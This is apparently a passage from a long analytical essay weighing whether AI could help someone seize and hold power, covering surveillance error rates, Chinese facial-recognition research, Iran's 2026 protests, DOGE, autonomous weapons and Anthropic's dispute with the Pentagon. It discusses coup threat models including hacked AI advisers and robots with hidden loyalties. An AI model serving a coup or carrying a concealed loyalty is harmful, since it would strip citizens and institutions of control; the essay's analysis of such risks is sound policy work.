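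The punishment does not have to be severe either. Someone who had just seized power could confine the flagged people to their homes for a weekend or cut off their phones. That would affect about 1% of the population for a few days, which might be enough if the other side needed those days to organise.

If the ruler scanned the population every month for ten years and the errors fell on different people each time, about 70% of harmless citizens would be wrongly flagged at least once. A single scan during a coup would cause much less resentment than ten years of monthly scans, so false alarms are a better argument against the durability premise than against the claim that AI could help someone take power.

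Plotters may not need to predict anything during the takeover itself. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for finding people the state already suspects. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone. Party leaders, senior judges, union organisers and well-known journalists are even easier to find, because their names and faces are public. But plotters can still fail to arrest someone they can identify, as the Soviet plotters did with Yeltsin in 1991.

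### What frightened people hide

A better reason to expect lasting errors is that people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. Citizens who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so the more a government represses them, the less its AI can learn from what they write. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, in which Yang reported that censorship AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially in crises, and that data from freer countries improved its accuracy. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law describes the same shortage of data in China and thinks foreign data makes up for only part of it.

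Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people can deliberately mislead the system. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and others leave their phones at home or invent new slang. Officials also distort the data, under-reporting trouble when their superiors want stability and exaggerating it when their superiors want vigilance. A model trained on these reports will repeat the distortions, and its output will look precise.

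More computing power would not fully solve this problem, because many people decide whether to join a protest only on the day, after seeing how many of their neighbours have gone out. Until then, they have made no decision for an AI to detect. Even the best possible system could only estimate the probability that each of them will join, and it would still be wrong about many of them. This is a stronger reason than the rarity of dissidents to think that better AI cannot remove the dilemma.

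The data problem would develop differently after a coup in a democracy. China's government has to learn about people who have been careful for decades, while a coup leader in a free country would inherit years of posts, messages and party membership lists from people who had no reason to hide their opinions. The data available to his AI would be most accurate on the day he took over and would gradually become less so as people learned to be careful.

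Fear of AI surveillance can also help deter protest, even if the AI is inaccurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know when the guard is looking. People who believe that the state sees everything will censor themselves even if it does not. The bluff weakens as they see the system make mistakes, but a plotter who needs people to stay at home for three days may succeed before they discover the system's limits.

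### Facial recognition and unrest in China

It is hard to measure whether AI surveillance reduces protest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Places with more AI might therefore have more protest even if the AI reduced it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *AI-tocracy*, a study of China. They collected 28,023 contracts that public security agencies had awarded to makers of facial-recognition AI, and matched them with 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020. The reports covered protests, political demands and threats such as a planned boycott.

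Beraja and colleagues first confirmed that unrest leads police to buy facial recognition. Where unrest was one standard deviation higher (a measure of the usual spread between places and times), purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. When they looked only at unrest they could attribute to the weather, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

Beraja and colleagues then used the weather to test whether the AI reduced protest. Rain, thunder and poor visibility affect whether people go out to protest, but do not depend on how much software the local police own. The researchers started with 18 measures of the weather and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then looked to see if weather that favoured protest led to less of it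 where the police had already bought more AI.

Having one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI than average reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, for example from four extra incidents of unrest to about three. Where police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the AI, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects lower unrest in well-run or technically advanced places.

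The evidence has limits. Although the weather is random, the amount of AI in each place is not, so some other difference between places could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues tested several candidates, including past unrest and the career incentives of local politicians, but this does not rule out others. The main estimate is also only moderately precise. In two of its four versions, it is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

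Reducing this kind of unrest by a quarter would also fall far short of protecting a government from revolution. The data consist mostly of local incidents, for which a few identifiable people may be responsible. Police may prevent the next incident by finding those people, but a national uprising has too many participants for this to work.

One of the smaller findings is evidence for the substitution premise in surveillance, but not in the use of force. A year after a police department bought facial-recognition AI, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of its new recruits had desk jobs rather than patrol duty. Software was apparently replacing people whose job was to watch others, but it was not replacing those who break up demonstrations.

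The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. A government that buys AI to control protest may therefore help produce better AI for that purpose without doing the research itself.

Xu Xu, another political scientist, argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that a dictator who cannot tell his enemies from everyone else has to keep the whole population reasonably content, for instance with public services. Digital surveillance lets him identify his enemies and spend less on everyone else. If Xu is right, fewer protests may mean that people are more afraid and worse off.

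Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, published a broader argument that AI policing entrenches authoritarian governments and concentrates power in fewer hands. It noted that these systems have also become common in American cities. A leader attempting an executive coup in the United States might not need to install many cameras, because local police would already have bought them to fight crime.

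### Health codes and blank sheets of paper

China also provides the best case against the idea that surveillance prevents mass protest. During the pandemic, the authorities gave people a green, yellow or red health code on their phones. A red code could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the system failed by sending healthy people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal, and that officials could abuse it. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province lost access to their savings, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.

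The depositors protested anyway. In October 2022, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing, and in November people in several cities demonstrated against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, but it also detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) also point out that the protests grew despite censorship and surveillance.

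The case supports the calibration dilemma less well than it first appears. Officials turned the depositors' codes red to stop specific people, so this was not an error by the system. Much of the anger in November was about lockdowns of whole neighbourhoods, which better prediction would not have made popular. Economic strain also gave the government a reason to change its policy.

The protests do show that identifying people helps the police little once enough of them act together. Suppose that 3.5% of a million people, or 35,000, protest, and the police use the same 99% accurate system. It now flags 34,650 protesters and 9,650 others, so nearly four out of five alarms are true. False alarms are a much smaller problem because protesters are no longer rare. But the police now have 35,000 people to deal with, and knowing their names does not give the police more officers.

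Surveillance lets the police visit protesters afterwards, as some protesters in China found. If people expect that, fewer will turn out next time. This is less of a problem for a movement that intends to win in a few days than for one that needs people to come back every weekend for a year.

The protesters in China also had a demand that the government could meet without losing power. A usurper whose opponents want him gone has nothing comparable to offer. He might lower taxes or release some prisoners, but if that does not satisfy people, he has to outlast them or use force.

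### Iran, January 2026

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the law on covering their hair, but many went on breaking it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026, in the largest demonstrations since 1979, and that the government survived through "extreme violence" and not through its technology. Its forces fired live ammunition, and it used foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, but they cite no source for the figure, so it should be treated as unconfirmed.

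A sceptic can use Iran as evidence that AI surveillance does not keep a hated government in power by itself. But Iran gives the sceptic much less reason to expect mass resistance to succeed. Protests on that scale failed because the government had enough people willing to kill for it, including some from abroad with weaker ties to the crowd, as in Bahrain. In the coup argument, AI would give a ruler such a force without the need to recruit people.

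In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), Lian returns to this dependence on people, arguing that however much an autocrat knows about his opponents, he still relies on henchmen to act against them, and they can shirk, disobey or defect. That is true of every government that has so far used AI against protest, and it would also be true of a plotter with excellent surveillance but an ordinary army. Iran's rulers had more than four decades to build forces that would shoot protesters. A usurper in an established democracy would have to find such forces within days, among soldiers and police who had sworn to uphold the constitution, unless he already controlled machines that could do so instead.

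## How governments and armies take up AI

A coup leader who wants to replace reluctant soldiers with machines must either build the machines or find them already in service. One objection to the deployment premise is that governments seldom adopt new technology quickly. Procurement law, old computer systems, a shortage of trained staff and officials who dislike change all cause delay, and a sceptic may expect them to slow or limit any attempt to run a state with AI.

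### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case that organisations will adopt AI slowly. It distinguishes invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (a person or organisation deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work). Narayanan's slides of the same title give the example of a language model, a code editor built on it, and people who use the editor to make simple apps. Each step takes time, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, even if its methods improve very fast.

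"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that delays will be longest where mistakes are dangerous. It cites a review of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. One reason for caution is that some errors appear only in real use. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help in warning a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could improve them only as fast as they could safely test them on roads.

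Even harmless technology can take decades to raise productivity. Electric motors had little effect for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs to suit the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so AI would have to learn it separately in each workplace. A ruler who dismissed a tax ministry's staff would lose any knowledge they had not written down.

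Like cars and hospital software, military robots are dangerous when they fail and hard to test realistically. But the safety delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe depend on someone caring about errors or a regulator being able to penalize them. A coup plotter might accept a robot that shoots the wrong person one time in fifty. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for the years before a coup, when ordinary officers and officials still decide what to buy.

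### What has happened since

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on everyday use come from August 2024. By then 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours (12 to 84 minutes of a forty-hour week), averaged over all workers. AI has improved greatly since, so these figures are weak evidence of how much people will use it at the end of 2026.

The newer evidence is mixed. Even at Anthropic, which has better access to AI than almost any other employer, researchers used it mainly as an assistant in autumn 2026. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will mostly help professionals rather than replace them, though one AI developer is a poor guide to how other businesses use AI.

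The American military began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025, according to a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That was only two years after Claude's first public version, much less than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. But an analyst who asks a model to summarise reports has not given it command of anything. By Narayanan and Kapoor's definitions, the Pentagon had adopted AI, but AI had not yet changed how the armed forces work.

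This matters most for a coup carried out through a hacked AI adviser, because commanders can start relying on AI for advice long before an army trusts it with weapons.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Says DOGE ‘Wall of Receipts’ Contains Inaccurate Savings Estimates* (2026), he did this by renaming an existing technology unit, which he ordered to modernise the government's software. DOGE was an advisory office rather than a department. Elon Musk led it until late May 2025 and promised to cut federal spending by $2 trillion.

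ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had written an AI tool to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes produced made-up values, listing contracts at $34 million when some were worth as little as $35,000. Old computer systems complicated another DOGE plan. *Wired* reported that DOGE wanted to rewrite the Social Security Administration's software within months. The agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, and its own earlier plan to replace them had allowed about five years.

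DOGE had more effect on staff numbers. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly 300,000 people in 2025, mostly through resignations and retirements, as the administration pressed agencies to cut jobs. Some agencies soon found that they needed people they had dismissed. In February 2025, the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons dismissed up to 350 employees, whose work no AI system was ready to do, and withdrew nearly all the dismissals within days.

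Courts also intervened, with less lasting effect. In February 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred DOGE's staff from the Treasury's payment systems. In March two judges ordered agencies to take back thousands of recently hired employees, but in April the Supreme Court suspended one order and an appeals court the other. In June the Supreme Court allowed DOGE's staff to use Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued.

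The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later checked the savings that DOGE listed on its website, the "Wall of Receipts". The table draws on GAO's audit, *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026), and on reports about it in CBS News' *DOGE's "wall of receipts" riddled with inaccuracies and unsubstantiated claims* (2026), IBTimes UK's *Official Review Finds Elon Musk's DOGE Savings of $110B Riddled With Errors* (2026) and The Daily Beast's *Musk Suffers Fresh DOGE Humiliation in Bombshell Report* (2026).

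| DOGE's claim | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| $215 billion saved in total | Contracts, grants and leases accounted for only $110 billion |
| $61 billion of this from ending 13,476 contracts | Nearly 2,000 of the contracts, representing $27.4 billion, had not ended; auditors could not identify the contracts behind another $7.2 billion |
| Savings from cancelled grants | DOGE gave too little information to check how it had calculated 96% of them |
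| Savings from ending 264 leases | An overstatement of more than $80 million; 108 of the leases were already due to end |

Some of the unverified savings may be real, since GAO noted that agencies might have reduced some of the surviving contracts. But the *New York Times* found errors in each of the 13 largest savings DOGE claimed, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s DOGE Gutted Federal Agencies, Cancelled Major Programs*. Fortune (2026) reports that federal spending still rose, reaching $7.56 trillion by 19 December 2025, nearly 6% more than a year earlier.

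The rise in total spending is weak evidence of bureaucratic resistance, because most of the budget goes to pensions, health care, defence and interest, which DOGE could not simply cancel. The law was a more direct obstacle. According to Techdirt, *Politico* found only $1.4 billion in real spending cuts, and even that money would go back to agencies legally required to spend it.

### Slow to save money, quick to gain access

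A sceptic can fairly cite DOGE as an example of the obstacles to adopting AI in government. It had the president's support and the world's richest man in charge, yet it fell far short of its target and replaced no major agency with AI.

A coup plotter would want to control the government's systems for payments, personnel files and communications, and would not need to save money. With control of the payroll, he could stop paying officials who opposed him. DOGE's staff got into some of these systems within weeks. According to Fortune, cybersecurity experts warned that access to payroll systems gave the group "unprecedented power and control" over Americans' information.

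Safeguards on DOGE itself lagged behind. GAO identified 206 people who had worked with DOGE at some point, but it could not establish the true number because records were missing. Business Today's *DOGE under scrutiny* reports GAO's findings on 64 of them: 38 had filed financial disclosures, 49 had completed ethics training and only 18 had completed training in how to handle records. Officials at the government's ethics office were unsure who had been responsible for ethics at DOGE. The White House said the staff had received the training, but it did not give GAO the documents it asked for.

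The audit of DOGE's savings appeared on 6 August 2026, 33 days after DOGE had closed. A court or an auditor working at that speed can correct the record but cannot undo a seizure of power that took a weekend.

DOGE was not a coup, though the critic Eryk Salvaggio has called it one. Its staff acted for an elected president and claimed legal authority, which is probably why many officials let them in. People who demanded the same passwords after dissolving Congress would have met more resistance. DOGE therefore resembles the early stages of an executive coup more than the final stage, because early on a leader can still present each step as ordinary administration.

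The job losses could help or hinder someone attempting a coup. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the Forethought report with Davidson and Finnveden, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that automation might remove employees who would have opposed or reported an illegal order. A ruler can also simply dismiss such employees, but loses their work if machines can't yet replace them, as the nuclear weapons agency found within days.

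### Who still operates the weapons

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises a concern similar to the coup argument. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he fears that a drone army might have too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could use it without anyone else's cooperation.

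Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades, but only for narrow tasks. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once a sailor switches it to automatic. Israel's Harpy drone searches an area for enemy radar and dives into it. On many newer drones used in Ukraine, the pilot picks the target, and software steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. These abilities would have limited use in a coup, where the difficult part is often telling a loyal guard from a rebel in the same uniform.

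An army that sends machines to the front instead of soldiers may still need many people to support them. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position north of Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. Soldiers controlled them remotely, and others planned the attack and prepared the machines. Buying such weapons in large numbers has also been slow. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline, according to press reports.

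Suppose someone plotting a coup wants to keep 100 drones in the air for three days, and each can fly for half an hour before someone has to change its battery. That makes 14,400 battery changes. If each takes three minutes, ten people must work at all times, or thirty in eight-hour shifts. This suggests that the plotter might need dozens of helpers rather than thousands, even including those who handle repairs and ammunition. Holding the country for years would require far more helpers, along with factories and imported parts.

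American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that would select and attack targets without further human decisions, both before the military develops them and before soldiers receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

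These rules could expose a plot by a company executive or a group of officers, because outsiders would examine the weapons twice. They are a weaker defence against a president, because the directive is the department's own policy and his appointees can waive the reviews or rewrite the directive. But they would probably have to do so before the army received the weapons, which would give officials and journalists a chance to notice.

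### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A supplier can also slow an army's adoption of AI by refusing to allow certain uses. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That September the two sides began to negotiate the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform, and the Pentagon asked for permission to use the model for every lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for operating fully autonomous weapons.

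NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026) reports Amodei's view that current AI is not reliable enough for such weapons. He accepted that operational decisions belong to the military, not private firms.

On 27 February 2026, just before the war between the United States and Iran, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal order four days later. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), he called the use of Claude a "significant supply chain risk" and cited an urgent national security interest. The department then gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in department work.

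Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under one of them, which applies only when an adversary might sabotage a system. It also found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the sense of that law, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that Anthropic's motive did not matter. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not think the law covered a supplier that openly enforced its own restrictions.

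Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's ban remained in place in the meantime.

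The dispute gives the friction objection some support. A company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for two purposes that matter greatly to the coup argument, and kept refusing despite considerable harm to itself. But the refusal restricted only the use of Claude. The Pentagon could look for another supplier, and someone plotting a coup would need to find only one that agreed.

The appeals court's reasoning could also weaken one of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend, training AI to refuse to help with a coup. If a supplier's motive is irrelevant, a government might call that training a supply chain risk too. A court could treat that case differently, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses and a coup is illegal. But the supplier might lose its contracts long before a court ruled.

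### Crises and small forces

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi put the friction objection to Hadshar, saying that armies buy slowly, existing suppliers protect their business, and people distrust technology they do not understand. Hadshar agreed that procurement can be very slow but pointed to the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built an atomic bomb within four or five years because it feared that Germany would get one first. She said competition might speed up military AI in the same way, though the United States could also move slowly if China did.

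The Manhattan Project shows that a frightened government can move fast, but it is a poor precedent for a small conspiracy. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to the guide from 80,000 Hours. It also created a new organisation for one purpose, which is easier than changing how an existing army works.

The Anthropic case is a more recent example of how a crisis weakens caution. The appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company while it considered the case. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the judges described the company's likely harm as mainly financial and gave more weight to the military's control of procurement in wartime. The Pentagon was removing an AI system, not rushing one into service, but judges who defer to it in wartime when it removes a system may well also defer when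 it rushes to adopt one.

Hadshar thinks slow adoption may itself be dangerous. An army that hardly uses AI gets little practice at checking it, and if a crisis then forces the army to adopt AI quickly, it has to check a lot at once. She would prefer a steady, moderate pace. But she cares more about whether the army is careful than about speed, and being careful could be difficult even with plenty of time. For example, if one company's AI were far ahead, the only thing good enough to check it might be the same company's AI.

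This argument is plausible, but it depends on the army giving up its caution in a crisis. An organisation that refuses to deploy untested systems is safer than one that learns by deploying them. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that an emergency may shorten the paperwork but cannot show how a robot will behave in conditions nobody has tried.

Like Davidson, Hadshar replies that plotters need only part of an army, which weakens any argument based on how slowly a whole army changes. Suppose machines make up 1% of an army's fighting strength and their share doubles every year. Their share would pass 10% in less than four years but take nearly six to reach half. Davidson thought 10% might be enough if the rest of the army stayed passive. The first units to automate might also be those that guard important buildings, where the work is repetitive and the ground is well known.

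Slow adoption still gives some protection, because while human soldiers make up most of an army, they can act against the machines if they learn the truth in time.

### Checks built for human speed

Hadshar's most general answer is that courts, laws and social norms developed over centuries to restrain people who worked at "human speeds", and it is not clear that they would still work if someone could direct a vast AI workforce. In South Korea in 2024, soldiers moved slowly enough to give lawmakers time to vote, which machines might not have done.

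Market regulators have adapted to automated trading. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which stop trading after a sharp fall so that people have time to respond. Governments could apply the same idea to an army, for instance by making robots wait before they enter a parliament and requiring two branches of government to approve any removal of the delay. But the regulators acted after the crash, when the markets still worked and the authorities were still in charge. After a successful coup, there might be nobody left with the power to write such a rule.

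Friction also slows defenders such as the courts. The president and Hegseth announced and ordered Anthropic's removal in less than a week, while the courts took nearly seven months to reach the September ruling and were still not finished in November. Everyone involved worked at human speed, and the gap would be much wider if AI helped officials draft a hundred such orders a day while judges still heard cases one at a time.

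Legislatures and auditors could also use AI, and 80,000 Hours suggests giving Congress and auditors access to the strongest systems. But they would need time to buy the systems, train their staff and protect confidential records. A law-abiding auditor has to take these steps, but a plotter can skip them, especially if he runs the company that makes the AI. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would then delay the people trying to prevent a coup more than the people attempting one.

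Delay would still lower the risk of a coup. Suppose the risk of a successful coup is negligible before an army automates and 1% a year afterward. Over thirty years, the total risk is about 26% if the army automates at once and about 18% if friction delays automation by ten years. If the country also uses those ten years to halve the yearly risk, with better tests, several suppliers and robots that obey the courts, the total falls to about 10%. Bureaucracy would cause the delay without anyone planning it, but people would have to work during those ten years to make the army safer.

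## The charge of technological determinism

Some critics accuse people who warn about AI of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and fixes the shape of society. They think these warnings treat AI as an independent force and so hide human decisions, such as whether generals buy robots and what companies train the robots to do. Applied to the coup argument, this is an objection to its framework, which critics think focuses on the machines when it should focus on their owners.

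Hardly anyone calls themselves a technological determinist. The political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's views. Whether the coup argument is determinist depends on how much influence over society someone must attribute to technology to count as a determinist.

### Steam-mills, tomatoes and atomic bombs

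Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill produced a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. The economist Robert Heilbroner took up this idea in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He thought inventions come in a rough order, because several people often make the same discovery at about the same time and nobody can skip many steps. He also thought a machine shapes the society around it, since a steam-mill needs workers with particular skills and managers to supervise them. But in his view, technology has most influence when a society has let invention proceed freely and has not yet developed ways to direct it, so determinism is a matter of degree and people can reduce it.

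The stronger view can lead to false predictions. Marx expected railways to dissolve India's caste system, but the country still has castes even though it has had railways since 1853.

The political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished two kinds of technology in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). The first kind shifts power towards one group, but would have shifted it elsewhere if it had been designed or introduced differently. Winner's example is a tomato-harvesting machine that University of California researchers developed and only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though Winner denied that anyone had plotted against the small growers. The second kind comes closer to requiring a particular form of authority. For example, a country with atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command to control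 them, whatever its citizens think of hierarchy. Winner thought a democracy might still keep that hierarchy from spreading to the rest of society.

A robot soldier could obey a court or a president, depending on what its developers trained it to do. In this respect it is more like the tomato harvester, whose political effects depended on its design and use, than the atomic bomb, which requires a strict chain of command. The argument Davidson and colleagues make requires only that AI would make a coup easier than it is now. They do not claim that advanced AI inevitably leads to dictatorship, in the way that Marx thought railways would end caste in India.

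### What Davidson and colleagues take for granted

Their wording mostly supports this. They write about what AI could allow people to do, call their scenarios illustrations, and think that early countermeasures could make the risk very low. They also recommend that armies buy from several suppliers, which would be pointless if the technology determined the outcome.

Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, use a broader test. They compared manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI may wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI does to marginalised people. They found determinism in all three, even though DAIR explicitly rejects it. They read each manifesto as treating the future as fixed unless people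 take the particular steps it recommends.

That standard is too broad. It would make Davidson and colleagues determinists because they call the risk significant if nobody intervenes, but it would also make a determinist of a plumber who says that a pipe will burst unless someone drains it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also examined only one text from each camp, which is weak evidence of how a whole camp thinks.

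They are right to watch for arguments that present the future as a single turning point with one good outcome. Davidson and colleagues tend to do this when they describe rulers nobody could ever remove and call for work on safeguards to start at once. A reader who thinks only of healthy democracy or permanent dictatorship may overlook outcomes in between, such as Hungary's sixteen years under Orbán.

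The argument that AI could enable a coup comes closest to determinism where it deals with automation. Its proponents expect armies to adopt AI because rival armies will, and companies to hand research over to AI because it works faster than people. Most of their recommendations are about how an army should automate and hardly any about whether it should, so a critic can fairly ask why they treat the decision to automate as more or less settled.

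### How competition can choose

Dafoe answered this kind of question in 2015, long before anyone made the coup argument in its present form. He thought that determinists had a good point but had seldom explained what would force societies down a particular path. His explanation, which he called "military-economic adaptationism", was military and economic competition. States adopt technologies for many reasons, including fashion and the personal interests of officials. But a state with a much weaker army or economy than its rivals may lose a war or copy them to avoid losing one. Over time, the arrangements that survive are the ones that compete well, even if nobody wanted them.

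Japan shows how military pressure from other countries comes and goes. Its rulers restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century, and for two hundred years no foreign army took advantage of this. American warships arrived in 1853. Twenty years later, Japan had a new government and was conscripting peasants into a modern army.

Dafoe also argued that people who stress choice and people who stress determinism can both be right, because they study different scales. Someone who studies a decade at one arsenal will find quarrels, accidents and decisions that could have gone another way, even though over five centuries every great power ended up with guns.

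The number of states that keep human armies can depend on how much pressure they face from rivals. Suppose one of ten rival states has automated its army. If each of the other nine has a 10% chance per year of copying it or losing its independence to a state that has automated, only about one of the nine will still rely on human soldiers after twenty years. If a treaty cuts the yearly chance to 2%, about six will. Automation would seem inevitable to people living through the first case, even though the lack of a treaty made it so likely.

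Competition of this kind could make the deployment premise true without anyone choosing that result. It gives much less support to the loyalty premise, because a robot that obeys the courts can win a foreign war just as well as one that obeys only the president. People therefore remain free to choose whom the robots obey, which matters most for a coup. The exception would be a safeguard that made robots slower or easier to jam in battle, since commanders would then be under pressure to remove it. A rule that makes robots wait before entering their own country's parliament would not weaken them in battle.

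The pressure to automate may also be weaker than Davidson and colleagues assume. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military strength broadly and after a delay, partly by making the rest of the economy more productive. If AI follows the same pattern, a state that used it widely in industry but chose not to use robot soldiers might not fall behind for a long time.

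Fear of coups has led many rulers to keep their armies weaker than they could be. Saudi Arabia has long maintained a National Guard separate from its regular army, partly so that each can check the other. A general would call this wasteful, but the royal family has kept it. A president who learned that someone might hack a robot army, or that its makers might have hidden a loyalty in it, could hold back from deploying it for the same reason. Davidson and colleagues presumably hope their report will have this effect.

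### When people believe that nobody can stop it

Belief in technological determinism can do harm even if the theory is false, because citizens who think a technology is unavoidable have no reason to vote on it. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised determinism's antidemocratic slant, and he finds the same slant in the doctrine of "permissionless innovation", which holds that companies should be free to try out new technologies without asking anyone first.

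Several critics make this complaint about predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Milton Mueller (2025), who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts governance. He is responding to the fear that AI will escape human control and wipe out humanity. He first made the argument, which does not concern coups, in May 2024, nearly a year before the coup report. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), he finds three connected fallacies behind that fear: believing that a machine can have general intelligence in the way a person does, ascribing human motives to machines (anthropomorphism), and assuming that a very intelligent machine would gain power over physical resources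 and institutions.

The first fallacy is less of a problem for Davidson and colleagues than for people who predict AGI, because a plotter needs particular skills such as hacking and weapons design. The UK's AI Security Institute could measure a model's hacking skill without deciding whether it had general intelligence. The charge of anthropomorphism does not apply to coups, since the person staging one supplies the motive. If Mueller is right that machines have no desires, they may be easier to use in a coup, because they would have no reason to turn on the plotter. His remaining point, that intelligence is not power, resembles the distinctions made by Bales and by Narayanan and Kapoor, and it has the same weakness when the plotter is already a president.

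Mueller's warning that belief in AGI invites authoritarian measures is more useful. A state that feared AI would end the world might demand control over who could buy chips, train models or publish research. Those powers would greatly help a leader planning an executive coup. Davidson and colleagues share part of this worry, since in their story a government monopoly on frontier AI makes Dr. Reeves's coup possible. They recommend that a government share the strongest systems with several independent groups, which would leave it with less control over AI than if it acted on fear of extinction alone.

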